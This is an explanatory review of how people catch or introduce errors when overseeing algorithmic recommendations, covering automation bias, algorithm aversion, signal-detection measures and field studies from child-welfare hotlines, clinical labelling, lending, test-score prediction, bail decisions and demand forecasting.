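# How People Correct Algorithmic Errors in Decision Support, and What Prompts to Think Again Change

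## What it means for a person to correct a machine's recommendation

Algorithmic decision support is software that proposes a score, a label or a decision to a person, who then decides. Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare agencies use it. The software makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is the person, who should notice them and decide otherwise. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

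Child-maltreatment hotlines in the United States receive over 4 million calls a year, and the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records about 15,000 of them, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a hotline worker decides whether to open an investigation. An investigation burdens the family, but a child may die if the worker misses a danger. In August 2016 the county began showing its workers a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the score works. Two statistical models estimate, for every child on the call, the chance of a later placement outside the home and the chance of another call to the hotline. The software ranks each estimate in twentieths to produce a score, and displays the highest one. If any child's placement score is 18 or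 higher, the case also carries a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

That label is a recommendation, a decision that an algorithm proposes to a person who has the final say. In other settings, a recommendation may be a score or a category. Suppose the label appears, but the caller has just mentioned that the children moved in with their grandmother last week, which no county database records yet. This is side information, a fact that the reviewer has and the algorithm lacks. The worker obtains the approval and closes the call. Her decision is an override whether or not it is right. If the children were safe, it was also a correction, because she replaced a wrong recommendation with a right decision. If the grandmother's house was no safer than the old one, it was a wrongful override, because she replaced a right recommendation with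 a wrong decision.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Missed error | Correction |
| **Recommendation is right** | Right acceptance | Wrongful override |

The table applies to decisions with only two options. When there are more, as with a drug dose or the length of a prison sentence, a reviewer can override a wrong recommendation without correcting it, by replacing it with another wrong answer.

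To fill in the table somebody has to know the right answer. Experimenters usually do. At a hotline it is harder, partly because the score predicts one thing and the worker decides another. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the county does not expect workers to follow the score every time: recent investigations, available staff and the content of the call all bear on the decision too. So an override by itself is no evidence of distrust, or of error. (They could study the question at all only because a software fault had put wrong scores on the workers' screens, and workers followed those less often.)

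### Too much acceptance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The term comes from aviation research by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong directive despite other evidence. She gave 80 students a simulated flight task with 100 events, and half of them had a monitoring aid. The aid failed to flag six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. The aid also issued six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although Skitka had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Yet they underestimated the accuracy of its directives, putting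 it at about 82 percent when it was 94. The aided group still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

Later authors use the term "automation bias" more loosely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses it to mean the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports this bias in both novices and experts, and states that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

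Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found that statistical formulas outperformed human judges, yet people continued to prefer the judges. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) coined the name and identified one cause. Participants forecast, for instance, how well business students would do, then chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay. The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. But participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human (in one of the four comparisons, the difference was small enough to be due to chance).

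Those participants had to accept or reject the model for a whole round of forecasts, whereas a hotline worker decides call by call. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that 32 percent of participants chose a model whose forecasts they could not change, while 76 percent chose it when they could shift each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The paper also reports that people tend to believe algorithms weigh information more consistently but humans are better at detecting exceptions to the rule, which is more or less a human reviewer's job. Aversion is not universal. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal treatment.

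De-Arteaga and colleagues call automation bias and algorithm aversion opposing phenomena, since the first leads to too much compliance and the second to too little. They add that most work on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, while most work on aversion concerns predictions about what people will do. The same reviewer can easily show both tendencies, accepting some wrong recommendations and rejecting some right ones. Telling her to trust the machine more, or less, would then reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

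### Measuring a reviewer

Two proportions describe a reviewer's record. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects, and the wrongful-override rate is the share of right recommendations that she overturns. The catch rate is nearly useless on its own, since a reviewer who overrode everything would have a catch rate of 100 percent.

In an invented caseload of 1,000 cases, an algorithm gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those errors, a catch rate of 40 percent, but she also overrides 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, or 5 percent. The final decisions contain 105 errors, 60 from the algorithm and 45 from the reviewer, compared with 100 if she had not intervened.

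When right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, a person who catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 5% of the right ones slightly increases the total number of errors. Her review reduces errors only if her catch rate is more than nine times her wrongful-override rate, and here it is only eight times. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, in which the overseer identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them, from synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either alone. This reviewer detects a fair share of the errors but does not achieve synergy.

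This count gives every error equal weight, but some errors at a hotline are worse than others. If most of the 40 corrections protected children whom the algorithm would have passed over, and most of the 45 wrongful overrides led to needless investigations, a county could reasonably prefer the 105 errors with overrides to the 100 without them.

A person who objects to a correct recommendation may be bad at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or may be too quick to object. Signal detection theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) credits to Green and Swets (1966), gives a separate number for each. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

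Imagine that every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong ones leave more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap: some wrong recommendations look fine and some right ones look fishy. Draw the doubt from each kind as a bell curve, with both curves equally wide. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful-override rate)

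The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about −0.25 for 40 percent and about −1.64 for 5 percent. Her d′ is therefore −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.39. A d′ of zero would mean she overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate.

Her readiness to object is a different matter. It is how much doubt she needs before she overrides, and the theory calls it the criterion, c:

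c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful-override rate)]

For her it comes to about 0.95. Zero would be the midpoint between the two peaks; a positive value means that she demands more doubt than that, and the higher the value, the less ready she is to object. (The sign depends on what a paper counts as the signal, so values of c from different papers are not directly comparable.)

She is already cautious by that standard, but because so few recommendations are wrong, she would do better to be even more cautious. If her ability to spot a mistake stays the same (d′ = 1.39) and her criterion rises to the point that minimises total errors, she makes roughly 19 corrections and 10 wrongful overrides, for about 91 errors. Her catch rate drops by half, but she makes fewer errors overall. Similarly, in the modelling in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral criterion is best when person and AI are about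 equally accurate, and a greater inclination to accept is better when the AI is more accurate.

Calculating d′ this way assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which one pair of rates cannot confirm. If their widths differ, a shift in readiness to object can change the calculated d′ a little, so a small change found in an experiment may reflect only that shift.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why it is worth measuring both d′ and the criterion. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation, and others saw recommendations that were right 70 percent of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that saw a recommendation than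 among people working alone, meaning that they needed less evidence to declare a theme present. An evaluation of accuracy alone would have missed this difference. However, participants were detecting themes, not machine errors, so d′ here measures skill at the task, and the criterion does not measure readiness to override a recommendation. Benk and Miller also infer that experts are as susceptible as novices, because task knowledge was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. That is a fairly bold inference from a sample of lay people from an online panel.

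### Borderline and typical cases

Overall rates can hide differences between kinds of cases, because a reviewer may do well on one kind and badly on another. The most useful way to divide cases is by their distance from the cut-off, the line between two decisions. In Allegheny County, the cut-off for the mandatory label is a placement score of 18. A borderline case is close to the cut-off, such as a score of 17 or 18, where small differences in the evidence change the answer. A typical case is far from the cut-off and looks like a clear member of its class, such as a call that scores 3 and whose caller reports nothing alarming. An algorithm makes a confident error when its recommendation is wrong and the score is far from the cut-off.

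Discussions of "hard" or "obvious" cases often conflate three properties that can vary separately: how far the score is from the cut-off, how large the error is, and how familiar the case looks. Consider some invented placement scores. If the screen shows 17 when the correct score is 18, the error is only one point, but it removes the mandatory label. If it shows 5 instead of 14, the error is nine points, but the recommendation stays the same. If it shows 4 instead of 19, the error is large, the label is gone, and the score looks reassuringly low. Familiarity does not depend on the score or the size of the error. A worker may see a score of 17 for a kind of neglect call she takes every day, and a correct score of 3 for a household unlike any she has dealt with.

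She can judge some of these properties but not others. The score is on her screen, so she can see how far it is from the line, and she can tell whether she has met a case like this before. She cannot see the size of the error, because she would already need to know the right score. A typical case is defined by both its distance from the line and its appearance, so the strange household that scores 3 is neither borderline nor typical.

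Researchers and designers disagree about how well people correct a machine's recommendations, and about whether slowing them down helps. Some hold that people do catch machine errors, because they have information the machine lacks and override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Others hold that people discard enough good recommendations to cancel out the errors they correct. A reflection prompt is any instruction, question, delay or required step meant to make a reviewer think again before accepting a recommendation, including "cognitive forcing" prompts, which the reviewer cannot skip. Advocates hold that such prompts lead people to correct more of the machine's errors. Sceptics reply that prompts do little to improve people's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (measured by d′), and mostly make them readier to object to both.

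## The case that reviewers catch machine errors

A reviewer can improve on an algorithm without being the better forecaster if she has some other information about the case and notices when a recommendation doesn't fit it. Suppose a hotline worker sees a score of 12, and county records show that two of the children have already spent time in foster care. She couldn't work out the right score, but she has handled enough similar families to think that 12 is too low, so she opens an investigation. On the many calls where she notices no such conflict, she lets the score guide her. If reviewers work like this, they will mostly override wrong recommendations, even if the algorithm is more accurate than they are on average.

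Reviewers may also know about a cost that the algorithm leaves out. In the later version of their hotline paper (2022), De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Van Donselaar and colleagues of shops with automated ordering. It found that store managers could complement the software by accounting for the cost of handling products in-store.

### The hotline fault

The best field evidence comes from the software fault in Allegheny County. For each call, the software looked up the family in several county databases, and for a time some of those queries wrongly returned zero. A family with a long record could therefore look to the model like a family with none. The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards, so for every call they had both the score that the worker saw and the one that she should have seen. The second is "correct" only in the sense that the model would have produced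 it from the right inputs. (Some inputs also changed after the call, for instance when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator, but De-Arteaga and colleagues think this had little effect on the scores.)

Their 2020 analysis covers 11,802 calls. It excludes calls that the county must investigate by law and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no decision to make on those. Workers clearly paid attention to the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58 percent of the calls it would have labeled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

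To see whether workers followed wrong scores, the researchers grouped calls by the score on the screen. Among calls that showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. If they had simply obeyed the screen, they would have treated calls showing the same score alike, whether or not it was correct. What happened after the investigations suggests that workers had good reason to make this distinction. More than half of the investigated calls with too low a score ended with a social worker opening a case for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated calls in that range.

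Other comparisons also suggest that reviewers catch machine errors. Workers investigated around 30 percent of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the calls whose correct scores were that low. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

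These figures don't measure how often workers catch errors. A score of 13 isn't a recommendation to close a call, so investigating one is an override only in a loose sense, and there were no follow-up visits to show what workers missed among the calls they closed. The figures also don't prove that anyone noticed an error. A worker who decided from the call and the records, and gave the score only some weight, would produce the same pattern without ever thinking the score was wrong. This makes no difference to the families, but it matters for the theory, because what protects them may be the worker's independent judgement rather than any scrutiny of the recommendation. Independent judgement would also explain how workers could make up for the fault on call after call, apparently without discovering it.

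### Scores that were too high

Workers corrected much less for scores that were too high. In most score ranges, they investigated these calls about as often as calls for which the same score was correct. They investigated them less often only in the highest range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at this more closely in the 2022 version, which covers 10,946 calls from after the tool's introduction. The displayed score was too low in 5,836 of them, too high in 2,652 and correct in only 2,458, although most of the errors were small. The fault removed the mandatory label far more often than it added one:

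| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Label should have appeared** | 891 | 1,958 |
| **Label should not have appeared** | 41 | 8,056 |

This version compares calls with the same correct score, and adjusts for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the screen showed too low a score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it showed the correct one. Reviewers who caught every error would only have made the odds equal, so the errors were probably not random. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, and families whose displayed score was too low seem to have been at greater risk than even their correct score implied. The odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high for these families.

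When the score was too high, the odds of an investigation were about 1.2 times as high as with a correct score. This could be mild automation bias. But investigations of these calls were no less likely to lead to services or a reopened case, so the extra investigations may have been justified.

Workers seem to have done worse on the 41 calls that were labelled by mistake, though the paper's two versions give different impressions. In the 2020 version, workers investigated 57 percent of wrongly labelled calls, compared with 66 percent of all labelled calls, which the researchers took as a sign that people resist a wrong label. The 2022 version compares wrongly labelled calls with similar calls that had no label, and finds that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly labelled ones. Both findings can be true, because a wrong label may persuade workers less than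 a correct one and still persuade them. With only 41 wrongly labelled calls, the second result misses the researchers' threshold for significance (p = 0.02, where they required 0.01), and they call it only a hint of automation bias.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that workers made up for low scores but not for high ones, and they do not explain it. One possible explanation is that scores that are too low are easier to catch. If a score is too low because a query missed an earlier foster placement, the worker can find the placement in the records. If it is too high, she has to notice that nothing in the records accounts for it, which is harder. Another possible explanation is that missing a danger is far worse than making a needless visit. The pattern doesn't hold for all human review. The paper cites a study of Maryland judges who showed the opposite tendency when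 they received wrongly calculated sentencing recommendations. They tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh and to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

The 2022 version adds another argument for keeping people involved. If the county had automatically investigated the same number of calls, choosing those with the highest scores, it would have investigated 66 percent of calls involving Black children and 51 percent of the rest. With workers deciding, it investigated 62 and 53 percent. That nine-point gap was no smaller than the gap before the tool, but it was smaller than the algorithm's fifteen points. The narrower gap doesn't show that the workers made better decisions, though, because it doesn't show which families needed a visit.

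### What a glitch can show

The study's great strength is that it used real calls. Nobody could ethically run an experiment that showed hotline workers false scores for children who might be in danger, and people may well behave differently when the calls are invented. The study is good evidence that trained staff do not blindly follow a live tool when they use one.

This is much weaker evidence that reviewers catch the ordinary mistakes of a working model. The fault corrupted the software's copy of facts that workers could still look up in the original records, which is close to ideal for a reviewer. In most of a model's errors, every input is right and the prediction still fails, because the future is uncertain or the decisive fact is in no database. A worker who checks the records then finds that they agree with the score. She can still catch the error if the caller tells her something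 new, but the fault doesn't show how often that happens. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when a decision that depends on predicting loan default or reoffending is passed to a person because the model is unsure, that person has no better access to the future than the model had. Human review does considerably worse in studies of bail judges, who also have to predict behaviour.

Another limitation is that the researchers judged workers partly by how closely they followed the correct score, which is itself only the model's estimate. A worker who resists a faulty score and makes the decision the correct score would have supported has corrected a software error, but she hasn't shown that she can outperform the model when it works.

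### Clinicians who knew where to look

The hotline workers had facts that the software had lost. People can also catch errors because they know the task and have learned where the tool tends to fail. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, who labelled terms in hospital notes. The labels came from a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts, and the notes were full of ambiguous shorthand ("MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or a medical student).

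When a clinician highlighted a term, the software suggested ten labels, and she could pick one or search the whole vocabulary. One group saw the normal suggestions. Another saw a weakened version, from which the researchers had deleted the right label for a quarter of the less trivial terms. A third group had no suggestions. This is how often clinicians who had suggestions went on to search:

| Type of term | Normal suggestions | Weakened suggestions |
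|---|---|---|
| **Right label in both lists** | 17% | 17% |
| **Right label in neither list** | 85% | 82% |
| **Right label deleted from the weakened list** | 15% | 73% |

Clinicians searched about five times as often when the software had failed as when it had succeeded. Searching is a fair measure of distrust in the list, so by this measure they were very good at noticing failures. Searching did not guarantee the right answer, however. When neither list had the right label for a term, clinicians with suggestions got only about half of these terms right, roughly the same as those without suggestions. The suggestions therefore did no harm on these terms, but clinicians were clearly better at noticing a failure than at correcting it.

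Deleting the labels did reduce accuracy. The software could normally handle the affected terms, so clinicians had reason to expect the right label in the list. They still searched 73 percent of the time, but labelled only 53 percent of these terms correctly, against 76 percent in each of the other groups, including the one with no suggestions. Some clinicians with the weakened list decided that no suitable label existed. Others settled for a near miss, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. Levy and colleagues conclude that clinicians were judging both whether the right label was in the list and whether the software should have been able to suggest it. That habit works when a tool fails where people expect it to, but misleads them when the tool fails on something it usually gets right.

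In the second part of the experiment, the software filled in labels by itself, and 85 percent of them were right. Clinicians accepted over 99 percent of the right labels, and the median clinician left only 17 percent of the wrong ones unchanged. If we generously assume that every change to a wrong label was a correction, the catch rate would be 83 percent and the wrongful-override rate below 1 percent. That would give a d′ above 3, compared with 1.39 for the reviewer in the invented caseload, which would be an excellent result for human review.

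But the clinicians also had to find terms that the software had left blank, and the pre-filled labels made them worse at this. They marked 58 percent of the less trivial blank terms, compared with 74 percent among clinicians who started from a clean page. On average, their rate fell 12 points from their own earlier work, while the clean-page group's rose 4. The terms they missed are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made. The clinicians did not notice the change, and in the exit survey they all said the pre-filled labels had made the remaining terms easier to find. Skill did not prevent errors either, since the clinician who accepted the most wrong labels, 58 percent of them, had been more accurate than their group's average in the first part.

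The exact percentages are shaky because the experiment divided only 18 people among several groups. A wrong label also hurt nobody. But the contrast between correcting what is on the page and supplying what is missing is large enough to take seriously.

### Lending, and whether the reviewer needs extra facts

*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) claims that reviewers can help catch an algorithm's errors even when they have only the information the algorithm uses, which side information would not explain. The researchers examined loan applications to LendingClub, a large American online lender, from 2007 to 2020. An algorithm set an interest rate for each borrower, and the company sent some applications to people for verification. According to the researchers, it chose some of these at random, even where no further review was required. They compared borrowers who had gone through verification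 with borrowers who had not but whose recorded credit profiles were identical.

Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict which borrowers later defaulted, beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted, which suggests that the reviewers were not just being cautious. Higher rates might have caused the defaults by making the loans harder to repay. The researchers tested this using a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding and found that the reviewers had mostly picked out borrowers who were already riskier. Woo and colleagues conclude that people improved on the algorithm by processing the same information differently. They accept that some of the rate increase may be conservatism, because reviewers may fear blame for a bad loan or distrust the AI.

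Reviewers may be able to catch machine errors without side information, by reading the same file better than the model does. That advantage may not last, since a better model could learn to read the file that way too. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) gives some support to this idea. In that study, bank managers often changed the risk ratings that a simple scorecard gave to commercial loans, and fairly simple machine-learning models reproduced the managers' ratings with more than 95 percent accuracy, mostly from financial variables. Much of what looked like intuition was therefore already in the data, though being able to copy the managers' ratings doesn't show that the ratings were right. An advantage that comes from a phone call or a visit is more likely to last, because a model can't learn from facts that nobody has recorded.

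LendingClub's reviewers may not have had the same information, however. LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* explains that applicants selected for income verification may have to submit payslips or tax forms. A payslip that contradicts the stated income is side information. The company also says that it checks applications at random "at times" and that it selects others using statistical models with hundreds of data points. It had verified 69.6 percent of the loans issued since 2008. Two borrowers with matching recorded profiles may still differ in whatever led the model to flag one of them, so some of the insight credited to reviewers could have come from the model. It is plausible that verification uncovered extra risk, but the claim that it did so without extra facts is much less secure, and the study does little to strengthen or weaken the side-information explanation.

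Other work on lending fits that explanation. *Rise of the Machines*, a presentation on automated lending, notes that human underwriters can consider more nuanced information about borrowers with thin credit files. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* examines loans that a small-business lender approved in 2024 and finds that the loan officers' terms earned more on average than the AI's recommended terms would have. The AI's profit is hypothetical and, according to a presentation of the study, assumes among other things that borrowers would have been about equally likely to default on either set of terms. The sample contains only approved loans, so it leaves out any good customers whom the officers turned away against the AI's advice.

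### The conditions behind these results

Reviewers in these studies worked in favourable circumstances because they had other evidence to consult. Hotline workers had the call and the county's records, clinicians had the whole note and a searchable vocabulary, and LendingClub's reviewers could ask for documents. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard this access, and the time to use it, as a key reason why workers coped with the fault. They also suspect that showing workers only the score helped. A list of the inputs behind each score might have exposed the fault, but it might equally have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

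The reviewers also had the authority to disagree. Clinicians could change any label, and the small-business lender's officers could approve loans that the AI had recommended rejecting. Hotline workers could close most calls on their own, but needed a supervisor's approval to close those with the mandatory label. The one hint of automation bias appeared in those mandatory calls. Forty-one calls are too few to show that the approval rule caused it, but it is what one would expect from a rule that makes one kind of override more difficult.

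Experience may be the hardest condition to preserve. Many of the hotline workers had learned to screen calls before there was a score, so they knew how to read the raw records and form their own view. In a county that keeps its tool for twenty years, nearly all the workers will have joined after it arrived. The researchers could not test how much the earlier experience mattered, and they leave open whether workers without it would have done as well.

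## The case that reviewers override in the wrong places

Hotline workers made up for a faulty score when they had the caller's account and the county's records. Critics of human review argue that people override recommendations at much the same rate whether the recommendations are right or wrong, so review adds about as many errors as it removes, or more. In signal detection terms, such a reviewer's sensitivity is close to zero, even if she objects readily.

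The objection that reviewers override in the wrong places is more awkward than the usual one about rubber-stamping. An agency can encourage a worker who accepts every recommendation to disagree more often, but the same encouragement will make decisions worse if the worker already disagrees in the wrong cases.

### Guessing test scores

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American high-school students' percentiles in a nationwide maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles with nine facts each, such as the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college.

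Before every block of five profiles, participants chose an adviser. It could be a statistical model or another person who had done the task earlier. The researchers told them that both advisers were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked the human estimates so that the two never differed by more than 2 percentiles. For 108 participants, the adviser's estimate simply became their prediction. The other 184 found it already filled in on the screen and could change it as much as they liked. (This second group got the adviser they had not chosen 40 percent of the time, which let the researchers check whether people monitor a preferred adviser better. They found no sign of it.)

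Participants who could not change the algorithm's estimates chose to use it 66 percent of the time, and the option to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points. Participants with that option changed 63 percent of the estimates, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged estimates as zero.

Sele and Chugunova measured accuracy by absolute deviation, the distance between the prediction and the student's true percentile in either direction. The average deviation was 17.4 percentiles for participants who had to accept the estimate and 18.0 for those who could adjust it (p = 0.04). The participants who could adjust it were more confident in their predictions despite being slightly less accurate. They rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who had to accept the estimate.

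The more damaging result is that participants changed the worst estimates slightly less often than the others, and by smaller amounts. The researchers counted a recommendation as a large error if it was off by at least 26 percentiles, which was true of the worst quarter. Participants changed 60 percent of these, compared with 64 percent of the rest. When they did change a large error, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the other estimates. Even if every change had been in the right direction, a typical large error would still have been 16 percentiles or more. If we treat large errors as the wrong recommendations and any change as an override, the 60 and 64 percent rates give a d′ of about −0.1, which means participants could not tell the worst estimates from the others.

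Participants did no better on large errors because they had the same nine facts as the model, and nothing on the screen shows that an ordinary-looking profile belongs to a brilliant student. This doesn't explain why they did slightly worse. Profiles that lead to large model errors may also mislead people. Someone who expects the student to be at the 50th percentile has no reason to change a recommendation of 50, even if the true answer is 85. She will change the estimates that differ from her own, and where the model was roughly right, her own estimate is likely to be the wrong one. Participants also tended to leave very high and very low recommendations alone, so they may have missed some large errors because the number looked decisive. They never learned how any student had really done, so they couldn't find out which of their changes helped.

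However, the four-point gap is weak evidence that people avoid the worst errors. Everyone saw the same 20 profiles, so the worst quarter consists of about five students, and something peculiar to those five could have produced the gap. The safer conclusion is only that participants failed to find the bad estimates. They were also lay people judging teenagers in a foreign school system, with no side information. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that adjustments may depend on the monitor's expertise and on what the monitor can see.

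### Bail judges and the defendants they detained

Bail judges have expertise, and they can see information that the algorithm does not use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, over 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial. By law they could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

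An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on both risks. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new crime, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else. The judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations. Defendants they released against the algorithm's advice had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than those they released in line with it. This gap could appear even if the judges had picked the safest members of a risky group, so it doesn't by itself show that the overrides were wrong.

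A proper test has to solve two problems. The first is that a judge may override because she wants to detain more people, or fewer, than the designers of the algorithm did, which has nothing to do with her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released 80 as well, starting with the lowest risk scores. Their measure is the difference between two misconduct rates:

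ΔM = (misconduct rate among the defendants she released) − (misconduct rate among the defendants the algorithm would have released)

A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking of defendants but uses a different cutoff has a ΔM of zero. A positive ΔM means her ranking is worse than the algorithm's.

The second problem is that nobody knows how many of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release would miss a court date. Suppose that 68 of them are also among the 80 the judge released. She detained the other 12, so we can't observe whether they would have appeared in court if released.

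To estimate them, the researchers relied on how the court assigns cases. Judges work in shifts, so those working at similar times see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone who scores below a given cut-off, so the misconduct rate among those they release is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those she released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

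They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that at their existing release rates the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The 90 percent is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge who did worse than the algorithm overall may still have made plenty of good overrides.

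Doing worse than chance here means detaining defendants who are safer, on average, than those released. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. If the court had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 percent. For both figures to hold, around 9 percent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, though this number is very rough because a small error in the 14.7 would change it a lot. Releasing everybody would still have meant slightly more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants rather than 13.2, since more people would have been free to commit it.

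How far to trust these results depends mostly on the extended line. If the researchers ignore the assignment of judges and assume only the best or the worst about detained defendants, anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges could do worse than the algorithm. When they used the assignment, but extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the remaining defendants, the share was at least 87 percent. It was 91 percent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so judges who worry more about violence than missed court dates don't explain the result. The comparison with random release is less certain, because its standard error is 14 percentage points and the true share could plausibly be under half.

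The judges also worked in poor conditions for review. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings lasted less than five minutes. They had some side information, such as the defendant's address and the details of the charge, but little opportunity to test it. Hotline workers, by contrast, could listen to a caller. But many real reviewers work more like these judges, and the judges' record is the best field evidence that discretion can do harm. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment.

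### Splitting the difference

Side information should help a reviewer to override in the right places, provided that she relies on it when she has it and defers to the algorithm when she doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people do this. They suspected that people instead take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and keep the weight the same from case to case:

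final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

They call this naive advice weighting. Averaging is reasonable and is often more accurate than either prediction alone. The problem is that the weight w stays the same whether or not the person knows something useful about the case.

In a made-up example, a baker forecasts how many rolls she will sell. Her software uses past sales to predict 100 each for Monday and Tuesday. The baker is a bit optimistic and would normally predict 120 for each day. But a school has phoned to order 50 extra rolls for Monday, which isn't in the software's data, so she predicts 170 for Monday and 120 for Tuesday. She sells 158 on Monday and 96 on Tuesday.

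| Method | Monday (sells 158) | Tuesday (sells 96) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software's forecast both days** | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| **Her own forecast both days** | 170 | 120 | 36 |
| **Average of the two, w = ½** | 135 | 110 | 37 |
| **Her own on Monday, software's on Tuesday** | 170 | 100 | 16 |
| **Software's forecast plus the school's order** | 150 | 100 | 12 |

With equal weights, she relies on the software too much on Monday, when she knows about the school, and too little on Tuesday, when she has no special knowledge. Changing w cannot fix both mistakes, because a higher w reduces Monday's error but increases Tuesday's. Even the best constant w, about 0.83, leaves a total error of about 21.

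Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. The experiment confirmed the bias towards a constant weight, which increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. The researchers then tested two remedies. The first showed people which features the algorithm uses, without explaining how it combines them. The baker would see that telephone orders are not on the list, and so would know to depart from the forecast on Monday. This reduced error by 25 percent. The second steered people away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, as in the last row of the table. This reduced error by 34 percent.

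Both remedies assume that the person can recognise when her side information is useful. This is easy when the information is a phone order for 50 rolls. It is harder for a bail judge who reads that a defendant has no telephone number. The algorithm lacks that fact too, but the judge may not know whether it predicts anything, and she can't find out from the algorithm's list of features.

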